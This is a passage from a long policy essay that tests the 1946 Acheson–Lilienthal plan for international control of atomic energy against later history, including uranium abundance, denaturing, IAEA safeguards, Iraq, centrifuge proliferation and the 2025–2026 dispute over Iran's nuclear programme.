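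The mining did great harm to the people who worked in it. Prisoners worked in the Soviet industry. The workforce of the Central Asian enterprise grew from about 10,000 in 1947 to 32,000 in 1951. At its peak the East German operation employed 40,000 miners in narrow, badly ventilated tunnels. Ichikawa reports that four-fifths of the East German operation's cases of silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust, began in 1949–51, when managers sacrificed working conditions to raise output.

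Gordin concludes that the Trust's hold on uranium significantly hampered the Soviet project, and that Groves had failed to allow for Stalin, who could impoverish civilians and strip occupied countries without having to answer for it. This seems right, and it suggests the Trust was rather more effective than classification. Even so, near-total control of the world's working mines delayed a determined state by no more than about four years.

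After that, the shortage disappeared. In the 1950s Soviet geologists mounted radiation detectors on trains, aircraft and helicopters, and found one large deposit after another in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. By 1970 the Soviet Union was producing 17,500 tonnes a year, which by Ichikawa's estimate made it the world's largest supplier.

American geologists had much the same experience. McKelvey, Page and colleagues (1951), in *Domestic Resources of Uranium and Thorium*, a confidential survey by the US Geological Survey, wrote that few if any elements are concentrated "under a wider, more varied set of conditions" than uranium. This directly contradicted the board's "very special geologic conditions". Rich American ore was still scarce, with known reserves of only 2,800 tons above 0.1 per cent uranium, and the geologists expected the country to keep importing. But they counted about 1.5 million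 tons in poorer rock, mostly black shale and phosphate, which the government could mine on a large scale in an emergency. Domestic production had already risen at a rate that they said nobody could have hoped for in 1947, partly because the government was paying good prices for ore.

### Ore as a point of control

How much missing uranium a control agency can tolerate depends on how much a bomb requires. The usual measure is the IAEA's significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It allows for losses in processing, so an actual weapon may contain less.

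| Material | One significant quantity | How the IAEA classifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | Direct use |
| Uranium-233, made from thorium | 8 kg | Direct use |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Direct use |
| Low-enriched uranium (less than 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Indirect use |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | Indirect use |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | Indirect use |

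Direct-use material can go into a weapon without further enrichment or time in a reactor. Indirect-use material cannot.

Mines produced 60,213 tonnes of uranium in 2024, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Uranium Mining Production*, an industry compilation. At ten tonnes each, that is about 6,000 significant quantities. An agency that accounted for 99 per cent of it would be doing remarkably well for a mining inspectorate, but would still lose track of enough for sixty bombs. The smallest producers, which the association groups as "others", mined 155 tonnes between them, a negligible share of the market but enough for fifteen significant quantities. Known resources come to another 7.8 million tonnes. The largest producer is now Kazakhstan, which was Soviet territory when Groves dismissed the ore there.

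Extracting uranium from poor ore takes a lot of digging, but no more than many ordinary mines do. At the grade and recovery rate of the Central Asian mines in 1946, ten tonnes of uranium would take about 25,000 tonnes of rock. About 5 per cent of today's uranium is a by-product of other mining, such as copper or phosphate, so an owner of all the world's uranium would also have to deal with other industries, including fertiliser production, which uses phosphate.

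Summerscales writes that by the 1950s ore was too abundant for control of the mines to work. Today, under the IAEA's standard agreement with states that have no nuclear weapons, safeguards (accounting and inspection meant to show that nobody has diverted material to weapons) do not apply to mining or ore processing. The full procedures begin once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. States must report exports and imports of less pure material, and those that have accepted an additional protocol must also give information about their mines. These requirements are much weaker than the ownership that Barnard and colleagues proposed.

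Enriched uranium and plutonium are easier to control because inspectors can weigh them in kilograms and far fewer sites hold them. A state cannot mine them and has to make them in plants of a few recognisable types, though the later spread of gas centrifuges made some of those plants much easier to hide. Inspectors who lose sight of a programme now ask about these materials first. After the military attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025, the head of the IAEA asked Iran for a special report on its highly enriched and low-enriched uranium (IAEA, 2026).

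The drawback is much less warning time than a ban on mining would have given. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else prepared could turn metallic plutonium or highly enriched uranium into weapon components in seven to ten days, and pure compounds of either in one to three weeks.

### What denaturing was supposed to do

The board proposed denaturing fissile material so that nations and companies could run reactors without holding material they could use in a bomb. The Authority would mix the fuel with another isotope of the same element, which ordinary chemistry cannot remove, and lease the mixture to them.

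Barnard and colleagues thought denatured fuel was safer for two reasons. No method then known would turn it into an effective explosive without removing the added isotope, and they doubted that anyone would find a better method without a very large scientific effort. Removing the isotope would require complex plants, though smaller ones than those at Oak Ridge. They estimated that a country that seized the fuel of one power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons.

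The board cautioned that developments not "in principle impossible" might change this position, and this was one of its main examples of why the line between safe and dangerous work would have to move over time. It was confident only about installations where the material was both denatured and too small in quantity for a bomb. It considered power reactors, which would hold much more, "more marginal", and called them safe only if they had some supervision and contained no additional uranium or thorium that could turn into new fissile material.

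Few of these qualifications reached the public. Time magazine called denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report and said the whole plan's effectiveness depended on it. The technical details were secret, so only a few insiders knew how denaturing worked. The idea sounded like a way of making the atom harmless.

Groves then called together twelve Manhattan Project scientists, mainly to discuss denaturing. The Department of State (1946) released their conclusions about uranium and denaturing on 9 April, twelve days after it had published the report. The scientists wrote that the report had never claimed that denaturing alone could provide adequate safety, and that such a claim would have been false. At most, denaturing could let the Authority license more kinds of work to nations.

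The statement also acknowledged limits to denaturing. The scientists estimated that building separation plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years, or only months if the plants already existed. Unless there was reasonable assurance that no such plants existed, they thought it unwise to count on denaturing for even one year's delay. They also conceded that in some cases denaturing "will not completely preclude making atomic weapons", but would make the weapons much less effective.

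The point about existing plants deserves more attention than it got, because it means that denaturing could never have replaced international control. Denaturing's value depended on a ban on national enrichment plants, which only something like the Authority could have enforced. No such ban exists. *Fissile material stocks*, a running count by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, lists fourteen countries that operate enrichment plants, including Pakistan, North Korea and Iran. In any of these countries, denatured uranium would at best give the shorter of the scientists' two delays.

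### The 20 per cent line and reactor-grade plutonium

Denatured uranium is still in use under another name. Low-enriched uranium, which fuels most of the world's power reactors, is in effect uranium-235 denatured with uranium-238. The IAEA classes uranium as direct-use material above 20 per cent uranium-235. Below that level, a significant quantity contains three times as much uranium-235, because a state would have to enrich the material further and would lose some of it in the process.

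This works well for a country that buys its reactor fuel abroad and has no enrichment plant. Its fresh fuel is of little use for a bomb, much as the board intended. It works less well for a country with a plant, because most of the effort of enrichment goes into the early stages. A government that lawfully stockpiles uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent has already done most of the work of reaching weapons grade. The 20 per cent line is a useful convention, but the metal's properties do not change abruptly at that point.

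Low-enriched fuel has another weakness, which the board's rule against additional uranium in power reactors was meant to limit. Most of the fuel is uranium-238, which makes it safer, but some of this isotope turns into plutonium while the reactor runs, and plutonium can also be used to make a bomb.

Plutonium from power reactors is a mixture of isotopes. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of heavier isotopes in its plutonium, which weapon designers do not want. Specialists call plutonium with a large share of these isotopes reactor-grade. If denaturing worked for plutonium as the board hoped, ordinary power stations would denature it automatically, and the plutonium in their spent fuel would pose little danger.

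Whether reactor-grade plutonium works in a weapon has been disputed for decades. In 1977 the American government disclosed that it had successfully tested a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. Sceptics reply that it never published the plutonium's exact composition, and that in 1962 the term covered purer plutonium than most power stations produce today. They add, correctly, that states with plutonium weapons have generally preferred purer material. But those states had a choice, and a government without purer plutonium might well settle for a less reliable weapon. The twelve scientists had already written in 1946 that denaturing might make a bomb less effective without preventing one from being made.

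The IAEA's rules reflect the pessimists' view. They exempt plutonium only if at least 80 per cent of it is the rare isotope plutonium-238, a composition quite unlike the usual reactor mixture. All other separated plutonium, whatever its grade, counts as direct-use material, with 8 kg defined as a significant quantity. This is surely the right rule for an inspectorate, which has to guard against what a state could do as well as what it would prefer to do. It also means that, in practice, governments no longer rely on denaturing as a safeguard for plutonium.

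### Theft and terrorism

The board worried about nations and did not discuss terrorists, but its second premise has probably held up better for terrorists than for anyone else. People who work on nuclear security often shorten the argument to "no material, no bomb". They reason that a small group might work out a design, as two young physicists had done at Livermore by 1967, but could not build and run an enrichment plant or a plutonium reactor. It would have to steal or buy fissile material that a state had already made. If states guard all of it, terrorists cannot build a nuclear bomb, however much they know.

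For a small group, the chokepoint is therefore the stored material, which every route to the weapon requires. Guarding it is a weaker form of control than the board wanted, because it relies on each government to protect its own stocks, but it does not require anyone to own the world's mines. It would fail if a small group could ever make the material itself.

The best public evidence on theft comes from the IAEA, which has collected reports from governments since 1993. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that the agency counted 4,626 incidents up to the end of 2025 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside official control. Only 359, or nearly 8 per cent, probably involved trafficking or malicious use, though the motive was unclear in another 24 per cent. Most of the missing items were radioactive sources from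 industry and medicine, which can contaminate a place but cannot produce a nuclear explosion.

About 14 per cent of the incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium, and that share has been falling over the long term. Police and customs officers usually seized only grams of material that might be usable in a weapon, though a few seizures involved kilograms, the most recent in 1994. Most traffickers were opportunists with little money or technical skill. In 2024, the IAEA (2025) received reports of 147 incidents and judged that three of them probably involved trafficking or malicious use.

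These figures are encouraging, but the database contains only what governments noticed and chose to report, and a competent thief with a committed buyer is least likely to appear in it. The IAEA does not know how many illegal sales have succeeded, and over the past decade it has heard of a few cases that looked better organised and better funded than the rest. Material is particularly vulnerable during transport. The agency has recorded 730 thefts or attempted thefts since 1993, more than half of them during authorised transport, and Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) puts the share at nearly 70 per cent for the past decade. Most of the stolen items were not weapons material, but any cargo is harder to guard in a lorry than in a vault.

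Plutonium is easier to control than ore because there are fewer places to guard, not because it can be accounted for more precisely. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates that at the start of 2025 the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, which is plutonium already extracted from spent fuel. The plutonium alone amounts to about 71,000 significant quantities. One significant quantity is therefore a much smaller fraction of the stock than ten tonnes of uranium is of a year's mining, which makes its loss harder to detect by accounting.

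Less than a tenth of the combined world stock of the two materials is under international safeguards or monitoring, and that share includes some 15 tonnes of Russian plutonium that American inspectors are probably no longer visiting. About 1,100 tonnes of the uranium and 140 tonnes of the plutonium are in weapons or available for them. The panel counts the other 430 tonnes of plutonium as unavailable, but only because it comes from civilian programmes or because governments have promised not to use it in weapons. Japan's 44.4 tonnes, all under safeguards, is more than 5,000 significant quantities.

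Efforts to reduce the stocks have stalled. In the 1990s the United States and Russia each set aside large amounts of weapons material and eliminated some of it. In May 2025 the American government cancelled its programme to dilute and bury surplus plutonium and offered the material to industry instead. Russia formally left the two countries' plutonium disposal agreement that October. France has said it will reuse material from its dismantled weapons in new ones as necessary. India and Pakistan are still adding to their military stocks.

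## Banning activities so that violations are visible

A government that already holds highly enriched uranium or plutonium could have a bomb within weeks. An agency that wants more notice has to detect the programme earlier, at the mine or the enrichment plant, but power companies also need mines and enrichment plants. The board addressed this difficulty with premises 3 and 4. Premise 3 holds that the plants are too big to hide, and premise 4 that if nations have no right to run them, anyone who sees a nationally run plant knows it is a violation. Premise 4 has held up much better than premise 3, although governments never adopted it for uranium.

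### The case against relying on inspectors

Barnard and colleagues studied inspection in some detail before they gave up on it as the main safeguard. They consulted a technical committee of Manhattan Project experts under Manson Benedict, a chemical engineer who had helped design the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge.

The basic difficulty was that civil and military work look the same. Suppose a treaty lets a nation run a reactor for heat and power but forbids it to put the plutonium into bombs. If the government decides to cheat, the reactor runs just as it did before. Until that decision there is no violation for inspectors to find, and other nations have only the government's word that it will not cheat. The board thought this put "an enormous pressure upon national good faith". It even expected the prohibition to encourage secret evasion, because rival nations would each have the means to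 cheat and a reason to fear that the others were cheating.

Inspecting one diffusion plant would have taken an estimated 300 inspectors. They would have had to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists and technologists worked, "probably including students". The estimate looks high today, when the IAEA covers the whole world's civilian nuclear industry with a few hundred inspectors, helped by cameras, seals and laboratory analysis. But the IAEA's job is rather different, because it does not attempt anything like the surveillance of individuals that the board had in mind.

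The board was too pessimistic about recruiting good inspectors, whose motive it thought would be "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Morale at the IAEA was good enough in 1992 for its analysts to work out from samples that North Korea had separated plutonium on more occasions than it admitted.

Its point about constant accusation was better. Foreign ministries might put up with being doubted, but inspectors would question a country's citizens at work, and sooner or later somebody would bribe or threaten an inspector, or be accused of it.

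The board still called inspection a vital component of any system, but it wanted to give inspectors fewer things to inspect and easier questions to answer about them.

### Making the mine itself illegal

The board proposed an activity-based ban, so an inspector who found a national uranium mine would not have to determine what the ore was for. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains that it is far easier to discover an operation that should not exist than to show that someone is running a lawful one unlawfully. The same rule would cover plutonium reactors and enrichment plants, so a government that began to build one would be in breach whatever its stated purpose.

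Banning an activity outright also makes it easier for governments to agree on whether a violation has occurred. An international body can use photographs and a site visit to determine whether a mine exists, but it may argue for years about what a government intends, especially if the accused government has allies among the body's members.

The board overstated the case when it called an illegal mine an unambiguous sign of "warlike purposes". A country might open one because it disliked the Authority's prices or did not want to depend on foreigners for fuel. The rule makes violations easy to recognise, but a violation is strong evidence of a bomb programme only if few governments would break the rule for other reasons.

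Barnard and colleagues concluded that every stage on every path from raw material to weapon needed some sort of control, and that control "at no single point" could be reliable enough to serve as the sole safeguard. Watching mines, the board's best-known example, was therefore only one part of the plan. Several weak checks can together give a good chance of detection. If a secret programme has to pass through four stages, and outsiders have a 30 per cent chance of noticing each, the chance that they miss all four is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent, so they would catch the programme roughly three times in four. This calculation assumes that the checks are independent. The real chance of detection is probably lower, since a government that hides one plant well will probably hide the next one well too.

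Ownership would have let the Authority choose mines and plants that were easier to monitor, whereas an inspectorate has to monitor whatever plants exist. The Authority could have left a deposit in the ground because its output would be hard to audit, or chosen one enrichment method over another because it was easier to control.

### What a sighting is worth

Suppose, using an invented figure, that 5 per cent of states are cheating, that every cheat needs a uranium mine, and that outsiders always see the mine. The probability that a state with a mine is cheating then depends heavily on whether mining is legal.

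If mining is lawful, many honest states will have mines as well. Say that 90 per cent of them do. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(cheating, given a mine) = 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 5.5 per cent.

The sighting has moved the estimate from 5 per cent to 5.5, so the observers have learned almost nothing. Now suppose that a treaty bans national mines, and that only 2 per cent of honest states still appear to have one, perhaps because an analyst misread a satellite picture or a company dug without permission. The same sum becomes

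P(cheating, given a mine) = 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 72 per cent.

The observers have seen the same thing in both cases, and they learn more from the second sighting only because the ban has removed most innocent explanations.

The assumption that outsiders always see a cheating state's mine amounted to premise 3. The table instead allows for mines that outsiders miss. It covers 1,000 hypothetical states, of which 50 cheat and 950 comply.

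| Rule | Share of cheats that outsiders see | Cheats seen | Honest states seen | Chance that a state they see is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining lawful | All | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |
| Mining banned | All | 50 | 19 | 72% |
| Mining banned | Half | 25 | 19 | 57% |
| Mining banned | One in ten | 5 | 19 | 21% |

Even when detection is poor, sighting a mine is much stronger evidence of cheating under a ban than it would be if mining were lawful. The bigger problem is that 45 of the 50 cheats go unseen. When outsiders see no mine in a state, the chance that it is cheating falls only from 5 per cent to 4.6 per cent. Banning an activity can therefore make evidence clearer, but the board also needed plants that were hard to hide so that there would be evidence to find.

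### Time to respond

A clear signal can still come too late. One of the board's criteria for any plan was that its danger signals should "flash early enough" for other nations to act. This amounts to a condition:

detection time + response time < building time.

Detection time and building time both start when the violation does. Detection time ends when others notice the violation, and building time ends when the violator has a usable weapon. Response time runs from detection until the others have done something effective about the violation. Warning time is building time minus detection time, so the condition is met when warning time is longer than response time.

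Another invented country has no nuclear industry and needs six years to get from a secret mine to a bomb. If others notice after a year and take two years to agree and act, they have three years to spare. A second country lawfully owns an enrichment plant and a stock of enriched uranium, and needs six months from the day it breaks the rules. Inspectors notice within a month, but the same two-year response comes far too late.

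Most of the warning time that the 1946 plan promised would have come from this difference in building time. No nation could lawfully have reached the second country's position, so a nation that cheated would have had to start almost from scratch. Modern safeguards provide less warning time, so they have to detect violations quickly. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, but by its own estimates a well-prepared state might need less than a month to make weapon components.

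Response time, about which the board said little, depends on politics more than on engineering, and it has usually been long.

### National plants under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The system that governments eventually built resembles the one the board had rejected. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material. They may still enrich uranium and extract plutonium in their own plants, provided the purpose is not to make weapons, and inspectors check that no material has gone missing.

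The safeguards do contain a small activity-based rule, because states must declare their plants. An undeclared enrichment plant that handles uranium is a breach whatever its purpose. But the original rule required states to provide design information about a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. A government could therefore lawfully build most of a plant in secret, and a foreign intelligence service that spotted the construction could not prove a violation. When an opposition group exposed Iran's unfinished enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, Iran replied that it had not yet been obliged to declare it.

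A revised rule, modified Code 3.1, requires governments to report a new nuclear facility earlier, when they decide to build it. The change places very little burden on an honest state and removes an innocent explanation for a hidden construction site. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report on Iran, identifies Iran as the only state with significant nuclear activities under comprehensive safeguards that does not apply the revised rule. Iran stopped applying it in February 2021.

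### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq was a party to the treaty throughout the 1980s, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They found the declared material in order. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the government began a secret enrichment programme that eventually employed thousands of people, some of them at Tuwaitha itself. The inspectors rarely went beyond the declared material. The UN Security Council did not send inspectors with the right to go wherever they liked until after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

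Their findings are a problem for premise 3. Iraq's main enrichment effort used a method that required bulky equipment and a lot of electricity. The Manhattan Project had used it at Oak Ridge, and the United States had since abandoned it. Western intelligence agencies largely overlooked the Iraqi effort, partly because they did not expect anyone to revive such an inefficient process. The board had worried about factories built on a principle that inspectors did not know, but Iraq's large plants went unrecognised for years even though experts knew the principle behind them.

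This does not quite refute the board, which had assumed that the Authority's own staff would be working in the country. Once inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq, they uncovered the main enrichment programme within months. It had stayed hidden mostly because inspectors were limited in where they could look, and large plants are easy to spot only for people allowed near them.

Iraq also came close to testing the timing condition. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, the government began a crash effort to make one bomb from the highly enriched uranium in its safeguarded reactor fuel. The plan relied on the months between inspections, and the war ended it before a bomb was made. Nobody knows whether the Iraqis would have succeeded, but even competent inspectors checking the declared fuel on a regular schedule might have discovered the loss too late.

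In 1997 the IAEA's board responded to the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program by approving the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to a state's safeguards agreement. A state that accepts it must tell the agency about more of its nuclear work, including mining, some research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and admit inspectors to more places at short notice. More than 140 states have brought one into force. The protocol goes some way toward the Acheson–Lilienthal report's demand for control at every stage, because it gives inspectors information about most stages, but it does not give them ownership of any.

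Without an additional protocol, inspectors can check what a state has declared but can say much less about what it has not declared. Iran signed an additional protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It has twice applied the protocol provisionally and then stopped, most recently in February 2021. The IAEA writes that until Iran applies it again, the agency cannot give "credible assurance" that the country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

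### Smaller plants

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* cautioned that the size of the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge was "not a law of nature", but it expected such plants to stay that large, "quite probably" for ever. The Manhattan Project had already tried gas centrifuges, which separate uranium isotopes by spinning at high speed, and had set them aside. By the 1960s engineers in several countries had made them work.

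Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, a blog post that draws on the work of the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp, recalls that enrichment once took nearly three times as much electricity as the industrial city of Detroit. By contrast, a centrifuge plant able to enrich uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. The board had suggested that the Authority, as a producer of electricity, should keep itself informed about power requirements, because enrichment plants needed so much power. This check would not detect a plant with its own generator.

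Centrifuges can also be shipped in parts. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, who had worked for a Dutch engineering firm, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan. His network later supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya through middlemen in several countries and a factory in Malaysia. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts, and two months later Libya announced it was giving up its weapons programmes.

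The Khan network is evidence for both sides of the debate about supply controls. Export laws failed to stop it for well over a decade, and many of the companies involved were ordinary engineering firms. But Libya depended on foreign suppliers, which gave intelligence agencies people to watch and shipments to intercept. They would have far fewer of both if a country could make its own centrifuges.

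Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that nearly all states are now in that position. He wrote that they could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled goods, and that a secret programme would be enormously difficult to detect. He based this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret American and British government studies. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". Kemp therefore wanted governments to focus more on why states seek the bomb and rely less on keeping technology from them.

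Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, praised the article but doubted that it would settle the argument over supply and demand, which had divided American specialists since 1945. Supporters of controls can point to an exception that Kemp himself allows. In *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview about the study, he said that a state also has to know how to run a research programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq seem to have failed at this. Export controls add to such a government's difficulties. The exception covers only a few states, but they include some of those that have worried other governments most.

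A second reply is that a centrifuge hall is only one part of a bomb programme. The government also needs uranium, a plant to convert it into gas for the centrifuges, and people to design and build the weapon. Outsiders may notice any of these, and they learned of Natanz and of Iran's buried plant at Fordow before either was operating. These cases are somewhat reassuring, but they exclude any plants that were never found.

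Kemp's evidence seems stronger on building centrifuges than on hiding a whole programme. Several of the countries he studied, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon, so their histories provide little evidence of how well a government could hide a weapons programme. Even so, premise 3, as the board stated it, no longer holds for enrichment. In the table of invented numbers above, centrifuges bring the world closer to the row in which outsiders see one cheat in ten. The board would presumably have answered that a ban on national enrichment is even more useful when sightings are rare. It would also have had to rely more on controlling the other stages, including mining, even though uranium had turned out to be too common to control easily.

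### Iran, 2025–2026

Iran enriched uranium in declared plants, under inspection, and always denied wanting a bomb. For most of two decades other governments argued about its purpose, as the board had predicted would happen if countries ran their own plants. Between 2006 and 2010 the UN Security Council came closer to the board's remedy by ordering Iran to suspend all enrichment, whatever the purpose. But the order applied only to Iran, which could call it discrimination because other countries went on enriching lawfully. The ban proposed in 1946 would have applied to every country, including the United States.

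A 2015 agreement with Iran, now defunct, set another kind of limit by capping enrichment at 3.67 per cent uranium-235. Inspectors can measure a level of enrichment much more easily than they can judge an intention. The IAEA estimates that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, or about ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. No other treaty member without nuclear weapons had ever produced such material. The EU told the agency's board that there was "no credible civilian justification" for it.

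That is a fairly good argument from likelihood. If honest states never enrich uranium to 60 per cent, doing so is strong evidence that a state is not honest, even though the treaty sets no limit. It is weaker evidence than a breach of the board's rule would have been, because a government might stockpile this uranium to bargain with or to show that it will not give in to pressure.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because it had failed to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several sites. The same day, Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began its bombing campaign that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly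 damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and the agency withdrew its inspectors.

Iran suspended cooperation by law in July. It signed an agreement on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but ended it in November after the agency's board passed another resolution. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judged that the uranium enriched to 60 per cent had probably survived the strikes, although Iranian officials said that enrichment had stopped. Iran also accused the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, of partiality, as Alvira (2026) describes in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*. The Acheson–Lilienthal board had warned in 1946 of such quarrels between inspectors and the inspected, but had not foreseen that foreign aircraft would bomb the plants under inspection.

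In early 2026 the agency saw in commercial satellite pictures that vehicles were regularly moving around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. It could not tell from the pictures whether anyone was moving uranium, repairing the entrance or doing something else. It asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused, citing the earlier attacks. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again.

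Diplomacy that summer did not restore access. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) describes a memorandum that called on Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium. A few days later, US Vice President JD Vance said that Iran had agreed to invite inspectors back, according to AFP's *Iran agreed to invite IAEA inspectors back into country* (2026). Iranian state media reported the same day that the Iranian negotiators' spokesman denied making any new commitment (Press TV, *Iran to continue IAEA cooperation under existing framework, SNSC decision*, 2026).

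On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports a vote of 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, and quotes Iran's reply that any non-compliance stemmed from the American and Israeli attacks. In a joint statement, published as the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four Western sponsors said that the referral was a procedural step the agency's rules had required since the non-compliance finding of June 2025, and that the board had shown "patience and prudence" in waiting. The board took fifteen months to make the referral, which only asks the Security Council to consider acting.

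The armed response had come much faster, within a day of the finding, but it ended most of the detection in Iran. The timing condition does not account for this because it treats detection and response as separate steps. Before the strikes, inspectors could account for the enriched uranium almost to the kilogram. Seventeen months later, in its report of 13 November 2026, the agency said it did not know where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* adds that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, and was asking for "incremental steps" toward the inspectors' return.

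Six days later, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the only inspections of the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The strikes probably lengthened the time Iran would need to enrich more uranium, but they did much less about the uranium it had already enriched to 60 per cent, if that survived. The agency also cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has, because its inspectors have not had access since February 2021 to the workshops that make and assemble them. Without those facts, other governments cannot tell how much warning they would have.

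## Why the plan was rejected and what replaced it

If the Atomic Development Authority had existed, it would have owned any enrichment plant in Iran, and there would have been no Iranian government stockpile to dispute. According to Premise 5, only such an owner can keep the system sound. No one has tried international ownership on the scale the board wanted, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from the failed negotiations of 1946 to 1948 and the record of weaker arrangements since.

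### Strategic balance

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles among nations, in locations fixed by the charter. This was to be the Authority's main protection against seizure, since a government that seized the plants and stockpiles on its territory could expect its rivals to do the same. The board called this distribution a strategic balance and wanted it to hold even if the Authority or the United Nations collapsed.

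The dangerous plants would go to countries chosen on strategic grounds. Each host country could choose the site and would receive the electricity. The board suggested something like a market only for the safe reactors, with countries short of coal, oil and water power probably bidding the most.

The balance also required that nobody could quickly make bombs using a seized plant. The board wanted small stockpiles, denatured where possible, and estimated that a government would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect a war. Baruch told the United Nations that one bomb might take twelve months, and perhaps much less if the government had prepared in secret.

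Secret preparation could upset the balance. Suppose a country seizes the plants on its territory and needs twelve months to build bombs, while its rivals argue for two months before seizing their own. The rivals finish two months later, and a two-month lead is too short to win much with a few bombs. If the first country has secretly done half the work beforehand, it finishes in six months and its lead grows to eight. The balance could therefore supplement the detection of secret work but not replace it.

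The plan's last safeguard against a seizure was that the arms race that followed would start roughly even. The board more or less admitted this when it wrote that a seizure would leave the United States time "to prepare for atomic warfare". Still, an even start would have been a large improvement for the Soviet Union. The board observed that, with Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos all in the United States, other nations could rely only on American good intentions or their own secret programmes.

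### The order of the stages

The Soviet Union would have had to wait for that improvement. In its section on the transition, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* fixed only the first step in the sequence. The Authority had to begin with raw materials, surveying the world's uranium and thorium and bringing them under control before it did much else. The United States would transfer its plants, stockpiles and bombs later, on a schedule for governments to negotiate. The report's covering letter stated that the United States did not have to stop making bombs when it proposed the plan, or even when the Authority began operating.

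The board argued that the timing of these later steps might decide whether other nations accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. This is true of the finished system but less true of the transition, which the board expected to last for years. A government had to consider what it would be left with if the plan broke down during that time.

Moscow would have had to admit foreign geologists and give up control of its uranium while the United States still had bombs and was possibly making more. The board suggested that the Authority might keep accounts of American production from its earliest days, but counting bomb material is a much smaller concession than surrendering it. The board also gave the reassurance that a breakdown would leave the United States "in a favorable position", from which Soviet readers could infer that their own position would be unfavourable. Soviet diplomats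 noticed the covering letter too. According to UN General Assembly records, another delegate complained in a later debate that the Soviet representative had again quoted it out of context.

### What Baruch changed

Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He kept most of the board's scheme, including the Authority, the strategic balance and the ban on dangerous national work, but was vaguer about ownership. The Authority would have "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities and "dominion" over ores, with details that varied by deposit.

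Baruch's main addition was a list of five offences, from possessing a bomb illegally to interfering with the Authority, with penalties that the treaty would fix in advance. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such a penalty, so he proposed an exception: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He also made it more explicit that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once control was working and the punishments were in place.

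Baruch was right that the plan had a gap, since the board had said almost nothing about what should follow a violation. But abolishing the veto probably would not have filled it. A Security Council vote could not have forced a great power to give up a seized plant, and a veto would not have stopped other countries from going to war over it. The bombing of Iran in 2025, for example, went ahead without a Security Council resolution. Abolishing the veto would therefore have added little to enforcement, while requiring the Soviet Union to give up its main protection in a body where it was nearly always in the minority. The United States would also have lost its veto over penalties, but it had much less to fear because it had so many friends on the Council.

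Time's *Atomic Age* reported in December that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had privately complained of American inflexibility, and that only Australia and Brazil still supported Baruch's demand for an immediate showdown.

### Gromyko's counterproposal

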